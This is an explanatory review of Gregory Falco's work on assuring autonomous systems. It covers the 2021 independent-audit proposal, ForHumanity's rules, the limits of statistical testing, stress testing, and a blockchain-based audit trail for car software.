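# Gregory Falco on assuring autonomous systems through independent audits

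## Who is Gregory Falco, and what does it mean to assure an autonomous system?

Gregory Falco is an American engineer and security researcher at Cornell University who studies how attackers defeat satellites, drones and other complex machines. His main contribution to the governance of artificial intelligence is *Governing AI Safety through Independent Audits*, a 2021 paper he wrote with 19 co-authors, including Ben Shneiderman. They proposed that outside auditors examine AI-enabled systems in settings such as transport, healthcare and financial trading, where people can lose their lives or savings if a system fails.

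The paper belongs to a field called assured autonomy, which tries to understand and reduce the risks of systems that act without direct human control. Assurance means confidence, justified by evidence, that a system will behave as it should. A clean record is only part of that evidence, because a drone that has flown for a year without an accident may be safe, or may not yet have encountered wind that its controller cannot handle.

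### From city infrastructure to spacecraft

Falco came to the subject indirectly, after earning a degree in hotel administration at Cornell and a master's in sustainability management at Columbia, then founding the smart cities division at the consulting company Accenture. Part of the job was telling governments what internet-connected infrastructure could do for them. According to *Gregory Falco*, a 2017 MIT News profile, officials asked whether the equipment was secure. The security specialists saw no problem, but Falco then looked for the protections and found none.

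Falco then completed a doctorate at MIT in 2018. The thesis, *Cybersecurity for urban critical infrastructure* (Falco, 2018), begins with a city's network of security cameras. Falco wrote known types of attack as rules and gave them to an AI planner, a program that searches for sequences of steps leading to a goal. The planner then generated the routes a hacker could take to compromise the cameras. A single system has hundreds of such routes and a city has thousands, so the second chapter builds a risk model for deciding which weaknesses to deal with first. The third chapter is about negotiating with the attackers. Falco writes that cities can find "all possible approaches" in this way, but that can be true only for attacks that the rules describe. Designers of autonomous systems face the same limit when they try to anticipate weather, people and stray objects.

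Falco began working on space systems through NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which funded his doctoral research and contracted him to build an automated attack generator for NASA's own systems. Wolverton writes in *Becoming a Space Computer Hacker* that the laboratory judged parts of the work too sensitive to publish.

Before joining Johns Hopkins University in 2021, Falco held a research post at Stanford and co-designed a tamper-resistant record of vehicle software. The audit paper dates from Falco's first year at Johns Hopkins, when SmallSat Show (2021), a space industry event, listed assured autonomy first among the subjects of Falco's laboratory. Falco joined Cornell in 2023. In 2026, the IEEE, an international engineering body, published the space security standard whose development Falco chaired.

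Falco approaches all of this from the attacker's point of view. He told MIT News that nobody can fix a system without knowing how to break it. In *Taking a Bigger Byte* (2026), testimony to a US commission on relations with China, Falco applied this idea to the routine data that drones give off, such as position, movement and power use. He argued that readings that look harmless individually let China work out in bulk what the United States is testing. For instance, high power draw with a steady position suggests surveillance of a fixed site. This warning is in tension with the 2021 paper, which calls for detailed operating records and for companies to publish anonymised accident data, because such data can still reveal patterns after the operator's name is removed.

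### Four terms and a delivery drone

LaPointe, Dahbura and colleagues (2021), in *The Johns Hopkins Institute for Assured Autonomy*, give the example of a drone that delivers goods to a family's front door. They ask what would happen if it mistook the window of the children's room for the porch and smashed through.

Suppose the drone's specification requires it to land within half a metre of a marked pad, keep five metres away from people and turn back when the battery runs low. *Verification* means checking that the drone meets this specification, and *validation* means checking that the specification meets the real need. If nobody wrote a rule about animals, the drone could pass verification and still drop its package on a cat asleep on the pad, which would be a failure of validation.

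*Certification* is a formal statement by an authorised body that a system or organisation meets a standard. In the US, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is the authority for drones, but car manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Car regulators mostly step in after something has gone wrong on the road.

An *independent audit* is an examination against set rules by a party that neither built nor operates the system. The auditor of a drone company might never fly a drone, but would check whether the company assessed the risks before launching the service, kept usable flight records, and obeyed the rules of the places it flies over. A company can do all of that and still have a drone crash. An audit adds evidence for trusting a system, and a certifying body or an insurer may rely on it, but someone still has to do the engineering tests.

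### Why learning systems strain the older methods

Engineers developed these practices for machines such as airliners and nuclear plants, where they could tightly restrict the surroundings and human operators dealt with the exceptions. Even for these machines, certification is slow and expensive. A delivery drone has to cope with washing lines, kites, snow and children. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020), the report of a workshop series that Falco attended, says such open environments complicate every part of assurance, beginning with the specification. Nobody can write down everything the drone may meet. The rules of the road are incomplete too, but human drivers, even 16-year-olds, are expected to fill the gaps with their own judgement. Engineers writing a specification can't assume that a machine has even a 16-year-old's judgement.

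Where a specification does exist, *formal methods* can sometimes prove mathematically that a program satisfies it in every state the program can reach. This may work for the software that controls the rotors, but it doesn't work for a neural network that has learned to recognize a porch from images, because no one has a formula for a porch to check the network against. Topcu and colleagues expect verification of such parts to be statistical.

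It takes many landings to show statistically that serious mistakes are rare. If each landing independently carries a probability *p* of a serious mistake, the chance of *n* landings without one is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below *p*, a tester needs that chance to fall to 5%, which takes roughly 3/*p* landings. Showing a rate below one in 100,000 therefore requires about 300,000 landings without a serious mistake. Those landings must also resemble future ones, so summer flights in Arizona are weak evidence about landings on snowy porches in Minnesota.

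Topcu and colleagues call the result a chicken-or-egg dilemma: companies need assurance before they can deploy at scale, but they can't complete the assurance without deploying at scale. One of their examples is delivery drones, which could have carried groceries to people at high risk during the COVID-19 pandemic, but the FAA allowed such deliveries only within a pilot programme. They accept that the FAA was right to worry, but complain that the limits also held back testing that might have resolved its concerns. They propose that regulators take calculated risks, but don't explain how to calculate them.

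Test results can also stop applying after a system is approved. If the company retrains the drone's network on new images, the 300,000 landings belong to the old version, and strictly speaking the count starts again. Even if the network stays the same, its surroundings can change, as when builders put up a new style of porch. Engineers call this *model drift*, and Falco and colleagues want risk assessments to include continued monitoring for it. The workshop report replaces the old sequence of designing, verifying and deploying with a loop in which verification is provisional and engineers keep re-checking the assumptions and revising the design.

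One partial remedy for a network that nobody can verify is to add a small conventional program that monitors its decisions and takes over when they look dangerous. On the drone, this program could block any approach to a surface unless the range sensor measures it as flat. Engineers could verify that rule once and keep it each time they retrain the network. The rule would keep the drone away from the children's window, but it would still allow an approach to the flat roof of the wrong house.

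None of these calculations accounts for an attacker. The figure of 300,000 landings assumes that mistakes occur by chance, but an attacker can search for the one scene in 100,000 that fools the network and stage it, for example by putting stickers on a stop sign. In the 2026 testimony, Falco reports having shown, with others, that carefully crafted inputs can degrade autonomous spacecraft. The workshop report also describes security as a precondition of assured autonomy and says that attackers have the advantage.

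### The Institute for Assured Autonomy

In 2021 Falco worked at the Johns Hopkins Institute for Assured Autonomy, which is devoted to these problems. The university's Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), which works closely with government, and its Whiting School of Engineering run the institute jointly. It began with $30 million from the university president's office. LaPointe and colleagues sort its work under three "pillars". *Technology* is about making systems reliable and hard to attack, *ecosystem* is about how they interact with people and older machines, and *policy and governance* is about the rules and public trust they need.

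Johns Hopkins APL's *Johns Hopkins Researchers Advancing Safety of AI and Autonomous Machines in Society* describes the first research portfolio, ten two-year projects that began in early 2020 and shared $6.5 million. Several are directly relevant to the drone. One team compared successive versions of autonomy software to catch failures introduced by updates. Another simulated traffic management for unmanned aircraft below 400 feet. A third, working on a simulated highway network, built a monitor of the kind described above, which hands control from the AI to a conventional controller until the danger has passed. The one project on vehicle policy combined traffic simulations of a Baltimore community with opinion surveys. None of the ten was about audits, and Falco, who arrived after they had started, is not among the researchers named.

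The institute has continued since Falco left. It launched a conference on assured autonomy with the IEEE in March 2022, and posts by the Johns Hopkins Institute for Assured Autonomy (2025) advertised seminars in November 2025, including one on making decisions under "distribution shift", which occurs when real-world conditions no longer match a system's training data.

The institute's positions overlap with Falco's but are not the same. In Inside Unmanned Systems' *Five Good Questions*, Cara LaPointe, then co-director, defined assured autonomous systems as safe, secure and predictable in their surroundings, and also ethical and beneficial to society. Falco and colleagues use a narrower scope, covering physical, emotional and financial safety but not effects on the environment or social justice. LaPointe also said that engineers will never design all the risk out of AI systems, so operators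 need tools to monitor them in use, and Falco and colleagues agree. She and the other co-director, Anton Dahbura, both co-wrote the audit paper. But the institute's own article of the same year emphasizes research, demonstrations and partnerships, so the audit scheme should not be read as institute policy.

### The workshops and the accidents behind the 2021 paper

The paper's closest precursor is a workshop series held in 2019 and 2020 by the Computing Community Consortium, which helps American computer scientists set research priorities. At the first meeting, in October 2019, participants collected problems. At the second, in February 2020, they looked at what existing research could do about them, and at the third they reviewed the draft findings. Howard Shrobe, who led Falco's research group at MIT, was one of the organisers. Falco attended the second and third meetings, still listed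 under MIT.

Eight of the paper's 20 authors are on the attendance list, and all eight attended the February meeting. The paper thanks the participants for ideas and discussion, and some of their influence is easy to trace. The workshop report describes the ability to find the root cause of a failure as critical, and the paper's audit trail is meant to provide it. The report also lists third-party oversight and setting audit criteria among the possible roles of government, but it does not choose an approach to governance. Its main recommendation is a network of research institutes.

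The authors who had not attended the workshops came from other fields. Christopher Hart had chaired the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents. Martin Eling studies insurance, Jerry Gupta worked at the reinsurer Swiss Re, and Frank Pasquale is a law professor. Ryan Carrier directs the non-profit ForHumanity, which lists Falco as its fellow for cybersecurity and audit. The paper's discussion of insurers, courts and auditors probably comes more from this group than from the workshops.

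Topcu and colleagues hold that autonomous systems need "a major re-think" of assurance and warn against merely adapting existing practices, whereas the audit paper adapts two of them, financial auditing and the aircraft flight recorder. The conflict is limited, since both practices concern how people check a company and investigate a failure, and neither is meant to prove that a neural network is safe. The scheme therefore depends on technical methods that the workshops found missing.

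Falco and colleagues motivate their paper with the crash of an Airbus A330, the two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, and crashes of Tesla cars, after which the National Transportation Safety Board asked the road safety regulator for stricter guidelines on automated vehicles. All of these involved what the paper calls a *highly automated system*, which analyses data, decides by algorithm and acts on the decision. Not every case supports the argument about learning, however. The 737 MAX software that pushed the aircraft's nose down followed fixed rules and acted on a faulty sensor reading, so that case supports closer oversight of automation in general but has little bearing on neural networks.

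The 737 MAX is also an uncomfortable example because the paper presents aviation, with its recorders and investigators, as the industry to imitate. Regulators had certified the aircraft, and investigators had already read the flight data recorder from the first crash when the second happened in March 2019, less than five months later.

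## What does the 2021 proposal for independent audits require?

By 2021, companies, governments and charities had published dozens of lists of AI principles, and the lists largely agreed. Falco and colleagues cite a survey of 84 of them, in which transparency appears in 73, justice and fairness in 68, and non-maleficence (the duty to do no harm) in 60. They call such principles worthy but of little practical help to anyone designing or using a machine. An engineer who reads that a robot should do no harm still doesn't know how tightly it may grip an old man's arm. The survey counted only what the lists contain, so it can't show whether any company changed its behaviour after publishing one.

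The 2021 proposal calls for an Independent Audit of AI Systems (IAAIS, pronounced "eyes"). An outside auditor would check whether a company meets three requirements, called the "AAA principles": risk *assessments* before a system goes into use, an *audit trail* while it runs, and *adherence* to the rules for its location and sector. Each industry would decide which of its systems need the audit and adapt the requirements to its own risks. In the University of Maryland's *Making AI safe with independent audits*, published that September, Shneiderman said the framework would still need testing and refinement.

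### How a law becomes an audit rule

The audit rules would come from existing laws, guidelines and best practice. Falco and colleagues want an open, consensus-driven process to turn this material into rules that allow an auditor only two findings, "compliant" or "non-compliant". For example, a law might require the operator of a care robot to take reasonable precautions. The matching audit rule might require a risk assessment that is less than a year old and signed by a named manager.

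They don't say who would run this process. The name and the method come from ForHumanity, the non-profit that co-author Ryan Carrier directs. Under the plan Carrier described in *Implementing Guidelines for Governance, Oversight of AI, and Automation* (2019), ForHumanity staff would hold daily online office hours on ethics, bias, privacy, trust and cybersecurity, and anyone could join. Once the staff thought they had found agreement on a rule, they would put it to the whole community, record any dissent, and send the rule to ForHumanity's board, which would make the final decision every quarter. ForHumanity's *Audit Manual for Independent Audit of AI Systems v1.5* (2023) adds that governments or regulators should approve the rules. ForHumanity reported more than 1,500 contributors in that manual and more than 3,200 in its *Guidance on Supporting AAA System Procurement v1.0* (2026). These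 contributors chose to take part, so their agreement does not amount to consent from others, such as care home residents.

When a question has no yes-or-no answer, Carrier's policy is to leave it out of the audit, break it into parts that do have one, or replace it with a duty to disclose. The public can then choose "which shade of gray they prefer".

The auditor would see inside the company, but the company's intellectual property would stay hidden from the public and competitors. Falco and colleagues still want companies to be open about known risks and what they have done about them, even when nobody can explain how the algorithm reaches its decisions.

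### One robot, three principles

Falco and colleagues illustrate adherence with a hypothetical assisted-living robot that lifts residents out of bed, reminds them to take their pills, and uses a camera to find its way around.

Before the first robot enters a home, its maker would have to list the ways the robot could hurt someone, rate each by probability and severity, and record what has been done about each. The ratings help decide how much human oversight the robot needs, so the maker might let it give reminders unsupervised but require a nurse in the room when it lifts someone. Falco and colleagues point to existing standards, including the British standard BS 8611, which lists 20 ethical hazards of robots and ways to reduce them. They also want the assessment to cover everyone the robot might affect, because developers have blind spots. A robot tested on healthy engineers may misjudge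 a resident with a tremor. They therefore propose asking users for feedback, which they admit was not existing practice.

If a resident falls during a lift, the audit trail should let investigators reconstruct what the robot sensed, what it did and what was happening around it. The trail should also cover near misses, such as a slip from which the resident recovers. Each industry would have to define near misses for itself. Besides using the recording, investigators still have to interview the nurse and look at the floor. Falco and colleagues concede that social robotics had neither a standard recorder nor a standard way to investigate accidents.

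Adherence means the robot must obey both its city's privacy rules and healthcare regulations. This can conflict with the audit trail. Bedroom video would be the best evidence about the fall, but a city might forbid the robot to store it. The maker could record only the positions of the robot's joints, which would satisfy the privacy rules but might not explain the fall. Falco and colleagues do not rank the principles, so whoever writes the rules would have to settle such conflicts.

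### Sector boards and local networks

For doubtful cases under the third principle, Falco and colleagues propose a national oversight board in each industry. Boards could have local chapters, so Nevada or New England might add its own requirements to those of a national vehicle board. Falco and colleagues accept that this adds regulators and costs money, but think many small boards would be more agile than one large regulator. They present this as opinion, without evidence. A robot that also drove residents to the clinic might be overseen by two boards.

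Because the audits defer to local rules, they also can be no stricter than the local law they are based on. ForHumanity supports gender equality, but it states in its manual that it will leave this principle out of its audit rules in countries that do not hold it.

A more aggressive option is to enforce the rules through the network that a machine connects to. The idea goes back to *Death by AI* (Falco, 2020), which Falco wrote alone. It argued that a city with thousands of autonomous systems cannot rely on their many makers to build in safety consistently, so it should build some safety functions into the network the machines share. Falco proposed a separate network for autonomous systems, cut off from the internet. In one of his examples, a car allows two seconds for a warning from the collar of a dog in the road, but congestion delays the message by three seconds. The network would tell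 the car about the delay so that it could slow down. In another, a faulty street light floods its neighbours with messages, and the other machines vote to remove it. The network would warn the light and its neighbours, let the light finish its last command if that is safe, and then disconnect it.

A city could use the robot's network to block any bedroom video from leaving the building, so the privacy rule would no longer depend on the maker following it. But the network could not control the robot's grip, because it controls only the data that passes through it.

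Falco usually thinks like an attacker, so it is surprising that he does not discuss dishonest votes in the voting scheme. If expulsion requires every machine to agree, one hacked machine can block another's expulsion. If a majority is enough, an attacker with many machines can expel healthy ones. The 2021 paper says only that the network must withstand attacks, though Falco did write that it was unclear whether these were the right functions or what they would cost. A city network that can eject unsafe machines could also eject others, and the paper's examples of networks built for control include Russia's attempt at an internet it can disconnect from the rest of the world.

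### How far does the comparison with accounting hold?

Falco and colleagues model their proposal on financial auditing. In their account, the US adopted Generally Accepted Accounting Principles in 1973, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, made listed companies follow them within 18 months. People have since trusted audited accounts, apart from cases of fraud such as the one at the energy company Enron in 2001.

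Agreement took longer than this suggests. American law had required audited accounts from listed companies since the 1930s, and the board that took over the rules in 1973 replaced an older one. AI auditors had no such law or board to build on. Falco and colleagues suggest a "building code" of minimum specifications for automated systems, but acknowledge that nobody had yet written one and leave it to future research. Without it, an auditor can check that the robot's maker assessed the risk of a fall, but has no agreed limit on the number of falls.

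Accountants can also add up items as different as a factory and a bank loan because they measure both in money, but there is no agreed way to add up harms as different as a broken hip and a breach of privacy.

A financial audit isn't really pass-or-fail either. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, point out that a company whose debts exceed its assets may be insolvent, but it has not failed its audit. The auditor establishes that the figures are right, and investors use them to make their own decisions. If IAAIS followed this model closely, it would publish the robot's measured rate of falls, and the auditor would vouch for the measurement.

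### Can a pass-or-fail rule capture a matter of degree?

Suppose a rule requires a care robot to have fewer than one harmful collision per 10,000 hours of use. A robot with 0.1 collisions and one with 0.9 both pass, although the second is nine times as dangerous. A third, with 1.1, is only slightly worse than the second but fails. Hazards that are each just below the limit can also add up, so a robot with 20 of them would harm someone about once every 500 hours. A thousand robots that each work ten hours a day accumulate 10,000 hours of use daily, so even one hazard just below the limit would cause about one injury a day across the fleet.

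Manheim and colleagues argue that where safety costs money, a numerical limit becomes a target, and companies have a reason to get as close to it as they can.

ForHumanity's *Independent Audit of AI Systems* describes three kinds of rules. A company must meet every "shall" rule. It can satisfy a "should" rule either by doing what the rule recommends or by documenting why it accepted the risk. For a "may" rule, it only has to record its choice and the pros and cons. This leaves room for judgement but makes a pass harder to interpret. If a "should" rule recommended padding on the robot's arms, one maker could pass by adding the padding and another by documenting why it accepted the risk of leaving it off.

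The best argument for binary rules is that auditors who may be held liable for a wrong answer want questions with clear answers. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, reports this argument and cites ForHumanity for it. BABL AI's *Conducting third-party audits for automated employment decision tools*, an audit firm's account of its own method, lists lower liability for auditors among the advantages. But NTIA adds that where no agreed standards exist, the audit may have to weigh several factors, and the auditor should then disclose the audit's scope and method. Falco and colleagues admit that automated systems lacked agreed standards in 2021.

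*Frontier AI auditing*, a report on companies that build the most capable AI models, proposes graded "AI Assurance Levels" instead. These grade how confident a reader can be in the auditor's findings, not how dangerous the system is, so they would not distinguish the robot with 0.1 collisions from the one with 0.9 either. Carrier's duty to disclose already offers a better fix. The maker can publish the collision rate, and a yes-or-no rule suits questions such as whether the maker measured that rate properly.

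### Who pays the auditor?

Falco and colleagues concede that auditors of AI systems were not legally liable for falsifying information or misrepresenting a system's safety. An auditor who approved a robot that later hurt someone would risk only their reputation. They also promise society "a liability shield from the independent auditor", which is hard to reconcile with the auditors' lack of legal liability. They suggest that professional societies, trade organisations or federal bodies could eventually license auditors, and fine or bar those who behave unethically. They worry about the *principal-agent problem*, in which an auditor who is supposed to act for the public may have reasons to please the company instead.

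Enron shows how strong those reasons can be. ForHumanity reports in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, that Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting in 2000. It also says that the two companies tailored contracts to loopholes in the accounting rules, so precise rules did not prevent the fraud and may have helped them plan it. ForHumanity considers Enron an extreme exception and says that the US fixed the weakness in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which restricts the other services auditors may sell to their clients.

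ForHumanity's manual applies the same idea to AI. A firm may not advise and audit the same client within 12 months. Auditors and consultants may not keep sending each other clients, ForHumanity can inspect the auditor's working papers, and the auditor is liable for false claims of compliance. These rules go further than most policies proposing AI audits, which gave little guidance on auditors' independence or qualifications, according to *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024). But ForHumanity is a private body and can impose liability only through contracts. The client still pays the audit fee, so an auditor who wants next year's fee has a reason to be lenient.

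*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing systems, most of them American, and describes a trade-off between independence and efficiency. Public bodies are the most independent auditors, but they are slow to add staff. Private firms that the client selects can expand quickly, but they may be lenient so that the client hires them again. Public bodies do much of the auditing in nuclear cybersecurity and aviation safety, where failures can be catastrophic. Private firms do most of the auditing of company accounts and radio devices, where Stein and colleagues judge the potential harm relatively low and the checks easier.

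This raises a doubt about the 2021 proposal, which takes its auditing model from low-harm settings and applies it to machines that can kill people. But the study is weak evidence. It describes who audits what and does not measure whether the audits work. It also uses rough proxies, such as the number of news search results as a measure of public concern. Its recommendations are for general-purpose AI models, not products like a care robot.

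The work of Stein and colleagues could also support the 2021 proposal. They would leave audits of a company's risk management and documents to private firms under public oversight, and much of IAAIS is an audit of this kind. For the more dangerous systems, a public body could choose the auditor and pay from a fund to which all companies contribute. This would be compatible with the 2021 paper, which does not say who selects the auditor. It would remove the auditor's main reason to be lenient, though Stein and colleagues warn that public tendering is inflexible.

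### The authors' declared interests

The people who proposed the scheme also had ties to it. The paper's declaration of competing interests lists Falco and Shneiderman as ForHumanity fellows, and Falco as a World Bank consultant on the regulation of autonomous vehicles. ForHumanity describes its fellows as volunteers, so the title does not imply a salary.

But ForHumanity has a financial interest in audits. It licenses its rules to auditors and consultants, who owe it fees when their clients pay them. In 2019 Carrier also planned to license a "SAFEAI" logo to companies that passed, so some of ForHumanity's income would have depended on companies passing. He contrasted ForHumanity with credit-rating agencies, whose clients pay for their own ratings, but money from audited companies would still reach ForHumanity, partly through the auditor. The declaration gives Carrier's position at ForHumanity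 and its non-profit status but leaves out the fees.

Several other authors had a stake in particular recommendations. Zee Kin Yeong led the development of the Singapore framework that the paper presents as an example, and Marina Jirotka had funding to study data recorders in robots. Christopher Hart said confidentiality agreements prevented him from disclosing his interests. The declaration lists no interests for Jerry Gupta of Swiss Re, although audits would benefit insurers, according to the paper. This is a good reason to want someone else to write the rules, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

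### A standing board instead of fixed rules

Manheim and colleagues want an independent AI audit standards board to do that. In 2024 they argued that creating auditing standards was "actively harmful", because inconsistent standards multiply and soon go out of date. Their example is ChatGPT, which within a year moved to a new underlying model and then gained the ability to handle images. A standard written for its first version would have missed most of what mattered. In *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) still call the current way of developing standards harmful, although they write more cautiously in the abstract that current approaches "can be actively harmful".

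The board that Manheim and colleagues propose would work like the one that sets American accounting rules, issuing guidance whenever a new problem comes up. It would start from general principles, add minimum rules, and set up working groups for areas such as medicine. They would also have auditors report a danger even if the company fixes it before release, because a company that brings an unsafe system to its audit has already failed to build a safe one. Carrier would instead give the company time to fix a shortfall and announce a failure only if it did not. Manheim and colleagues accept that auditors may have to sign confidentiality agreements, but want those agreements to be public so that readers know what an auditor was not free to say.

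Falco and colleagues could reply that IAAIS was always meant to change. ForHumanity keeps revising its rules, its certificates last 12 months, and a company has until its next annual audit to meet a new rule. So both sides want a permanent body that updates the rules, and both cite accounting as their model. Still, software can change a lot in 12 months. The manual requires a new certificate after "significant changes", and gives examples such as a change of ownership or a complaint, but it doesn't list retraining the robot's network.

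The remaining disagreement is about who controls the rules. Manheim and colleagues want regulators, companies, auditors and the public all involved in a board. They admit that a board would not by itself stop an industry from capturing its regulators, and they don't say who would appoint or fund the board. The sector boards in the 2021 proposal could fill this role if governments appointed them and let them write the audit rules as well as settle disputes. ForHumanity could then submit draft rules like anyone else, but would not have the final say.

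## What technical evidence would an auditor examine?

An auditor needs a specification to check a machine against. In 2021, Falco and colleagues suggested a "building code" that would provide one. It would also serve as a template, and developers who filled it in would have to disclose their system's risks and start addressing them. Other researchers had already proposed such codes for ordinary software and medical devices.

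Companies began documenting their systems in standard forms, such as Microsoft's datasheets for training data and Google's Model Cards for models. An auditor can use these to learn what a company knows about its model. But they set no limits, so a company can complete every section and still sell a dangerous robot.

### From a building code to a space standard

IEEE 3536, the space security standard whose development Falco chaired, is a related kind of document. The IEEE approved it in March 2026 and published it in July. IEEE (2026) describes it as a technical process for designing secure space systems component by component. It covers security, not how an AI system behaves.

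The working group for IEEE's *P3536* described the steps in the document while still drafting it. An organisation first documents the failures that would defeat its mission. For each failure, engineers use existing design documents to mark out the relevant part of the system. They then work out how an attacker could reach that part and what would protect it, and check that each threat and protection traces back to the failure. This produces a list of new technical requirements.

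*Secure-by-component* (2024), by Viswanathan, Bailey and colleagues including Falco, applies the underlying method to a star tracker, a camera that works out which way a spacecraft is pointing by comparing the stars it sees with a catalogue. An attacker could alter the catalogue, feed the tracker false data or flood it with commands. The analysis produced 35 requirements. For example, an auditor could check the requirement that the tracker use cryptography to detect changes to its star map.

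With this process, engineers work out their own requirements, whereas a building code might set them directly, such as the minimum width of a staircase. Viswanathan and colleagues argue that missions differ too much for one design. A cheap miniature satellite may not have the resources to encrypt all its internal messages, and may not need to. *Minimum Requirements for Space System Cybersecurity* (2024) is closer to a building code. It starts from one failure that every operator wants to avoid, the permanent loss of control of a satellite, and looks for the smallest set of design principles that would prevent it.

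An auditor using such a standard could trace every requirement back to a failure, but would still have to judge whether the company had listed the right failures. Viswanathan and colleagues also warn that a system built from secure parts may still be insecure. They think the method would work for autonomous systems, and it probably would for some parts of a care robot. For example, engineers could require the robot to reject forged commands to its arm. Writing a "shall" statement for the network that has to recognise a resident's tremor is much harder, and security requirements alone wouldn't prevent the robot from gripping too hard.

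### Searching for failures before release

Falco and colleagues recommend formal methods for features that engineers understand well, and suggest stress tests where nobody can list every situation the machine may meet. Falco and Gilpin (2021) proposed a framework for such tests in *A stress testing framework for autonomous system verification and validation (v&v)*.

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes an earlier method of stress testing, in which a search program looks for the most likely sequence of events that ends in failure. The program runs the system in simulation and learns from each run, without information about the system's inner workings. Suppose a delivery drone crashes if it meets one freak gust, with a probability of one in 100,000, or three ordinary gusts in a row, each with a probability of one in ten. If the gusts are independent, the second sequence has a probability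 of one in 1,000, which makes it a hundred times as likely as the first, so engineers should deal with it first. The researchers used the method on a prototype collision avoidance system for aircraft to find the most likely ways for two planes to nearly collide.

Scripted tests can easily miss such sequences. Hickey and Vlahopoulos (2026), in *Unsupervised testing of autonomy software*, point out that some rare failures of autonomous ground vehicles occur only with a precise combination of inputs. Ten conditions that can each take five values produce almost ten million combinations, and a tester who writes scenarios by hand will cover very few of them.

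A variant of adaptive stress testing looks for failures that occur in one system but not in another. This would be useful whenever a company retrains its drone, because the search could focus on what the new version does worse than the old one.

The auditor should also ask what the simulator contains and how long the search ran. If the simulator has no washing lines, the search can't find a collision with one. Unlike 300,000 representative landings, a search that finds no failure doesn't give a failure rate.

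### A record of the software in a car

Test results apply to a particular version of the software, so the auditor also needs to know which version is in use. This is hard to find out in a car. A modern car can contain hundreds of small computers, or modules, that control things like the brakes and airbags. Dealers update them, manufacturers update them over the air, and some owners reprogram them or fit modules from scrapped cars, which the manufacturer may never know.

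Falco and Siegel (2020), in *A Distributed 'Black Box' Audit Trail Design Specification*, propose a recorder for this problem. It relies on *hashes*, which are short strings that a program computes from data. The same data always give the same hash, a tiny change gives a completely different one, and working back from the hash to the data is impractical. A *distributed hash table* spreads records across many computers, so each stores only part of the table but can look up the rest with a key.

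The recorder has three levels:

1. Each module computes a hash of its software version and the date and time. It does this at set intervals and after events such as someone plugging in a diagnostic tool. The modules keep the hashes in a distributed hash table on the car's internal network.
2. The head unit, the computer behind the dashboard screen, computes a single "meta-hash" of the whole table. It writes this to Ethereum, a public blockchain, which is a shared log that thousands of computers copy and check.
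3. The manufacturer compares the meta-hash with a list of approved combinations. If it isn't on the list, the manufacturer can call the car in for service, send an emergency update or immobilise the car until someone reinstalls the software.

Immobilising the car is a risky response, because an attacker could then stop it by corrupting one module's entry.

Falco and Siegel first considered connecting every module directly to the blockchain. But even the smallest blockchain program needs over 1 MB of memory, which many modules can't spare, and each module would also need its own internet connection. A node of a distributed hash table can need as little as 1–2 KB of permanent memory. However, a hash table alone is open to many kinds of attack, and the manufacturer would have to query several modules in each car to collect the full record. Falco and Siegel therefore use the hash table inside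 the car and the blockchain outside it.

Falco and Siegel chose Ethereum, a large public blockchain, because an attacker would need more than half of its computing power to rewrite it. That argument stopped applying in September 2022, when Ethereum moved to *proof of stake*, in which the participants who confirm new entries deposit some of its currency and can lose it if they cheat. An attacker now needs a large share of the deposits instead. Getting that share would still be extremely expensive, so Ethereum is probably still a sound choice, but an auditor would have to check who holds the deposits. The original argument still applies to Bitcoin, which Falco and Siegel mention as an alternative.

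### Rebuilding a lost bit

A module can fail before the head unit has copied its data. For systems that need extra protection, Falco and Siegel suggest grouping several devices and using one to store *parity* bits. That device sets each bit so that the bits in that position across all the devices add up to an even number.

The devices in their example are the head unit, the telematics module (which connects the car to the outside world), the instrument panel and the body control module, which stores the parity bits. The table below shows the third bit of each, along with two things that could go wrong.

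| Device | Original bit | Head unit fails | Telematics bit changes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Head unit | 1 | ? | 1 |
| Telematics module | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Instrument panel | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Body control module (parity) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum | 2 | 1 + ? | 3 |

If the head unit fails, the other three bits add up to 1, so the missing bit must be 1 to make the sum even. Repeating this calculation at every position rebuilds everything the head unit had stored in the group.

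If somebody silently changes the telematics bit from 0 to 1, the sum becomes 3, an odd number, which shows that something is wrong. But flipping any one of the four bits would make the sum even again, so parity can't show which device changed. If an attacker changes the bits at the same position in two devices, the sum stays even and the check misses the change.

Falco and Siegel write that the system can detect and correct such disparities, but doing so requires another way to find the faulty device. Three full copies of the data would make this possible, since the two that match would show which one is wrong, but they would take more memory.

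### Can the manufacturer keep a list of every safe combination?

Suppose a car has 50 modules, each of which can run either of two versions, and all the versions are compatible with one another. There are 2<sup>50</sup> safe combinations, or about 1.1 quadrillion. A list with one 32-byte hash per combination would take up about 36 petabytes for a single model of car. Adding a third compatible version of one module would make the list 50% longer.

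The manufacturer could avoid this by approving only fixed bundles of software, which would be sensible anyway because nobody can test a quadrillion combinations. It could also check each module separately against a list of 100 approved hashes, with extra rules for versions that don't work together. This would also show which module is wrong, whereas a meta-hash only shows that something in the car doesn't match.

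Including the date and time in the hash causes a more basic problem. If a module hashes its version together with the time, the result changes at every reading, even when the software hasn't changed, so no list drawn up in advance can contain it. Serial numbers, which Falco and Siegel also mention as a possible input, would make the hash different for every car. Both problems could easily be fixed by hashing the version alone and storing the time and serial number next to the hash. The published design doesn't separate them, and its third level can't work without that change.

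The recorder also depends on each module to report its version accurately. Falco and Siegel note that some kinds of reprogramming leave the old version label on new code. A hacked module with the old label would produce an approved but false entry, which the blockchain would preserve permanently. Hashing the code would help, but malicious code could still send a saved copy of the correct hash. To prevent this, a separate chip that the module's software can't alter would have to compute the hash.

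This is a design, and Falco and Siegel report no measurements of it. They say an attacker could still compromise the system, though with more effort than current cars require. Stanford, where Falco was working at the time, makes a stronger claim in its licensing advertisement, *"Black Box" for Automated Vehicle Data*. It describes the invention as a proof of concept with a US patent and says it "guarantees" the data even if large parts of the system are destroyed, but the parity scheme can rebuild only one lost device in each group.

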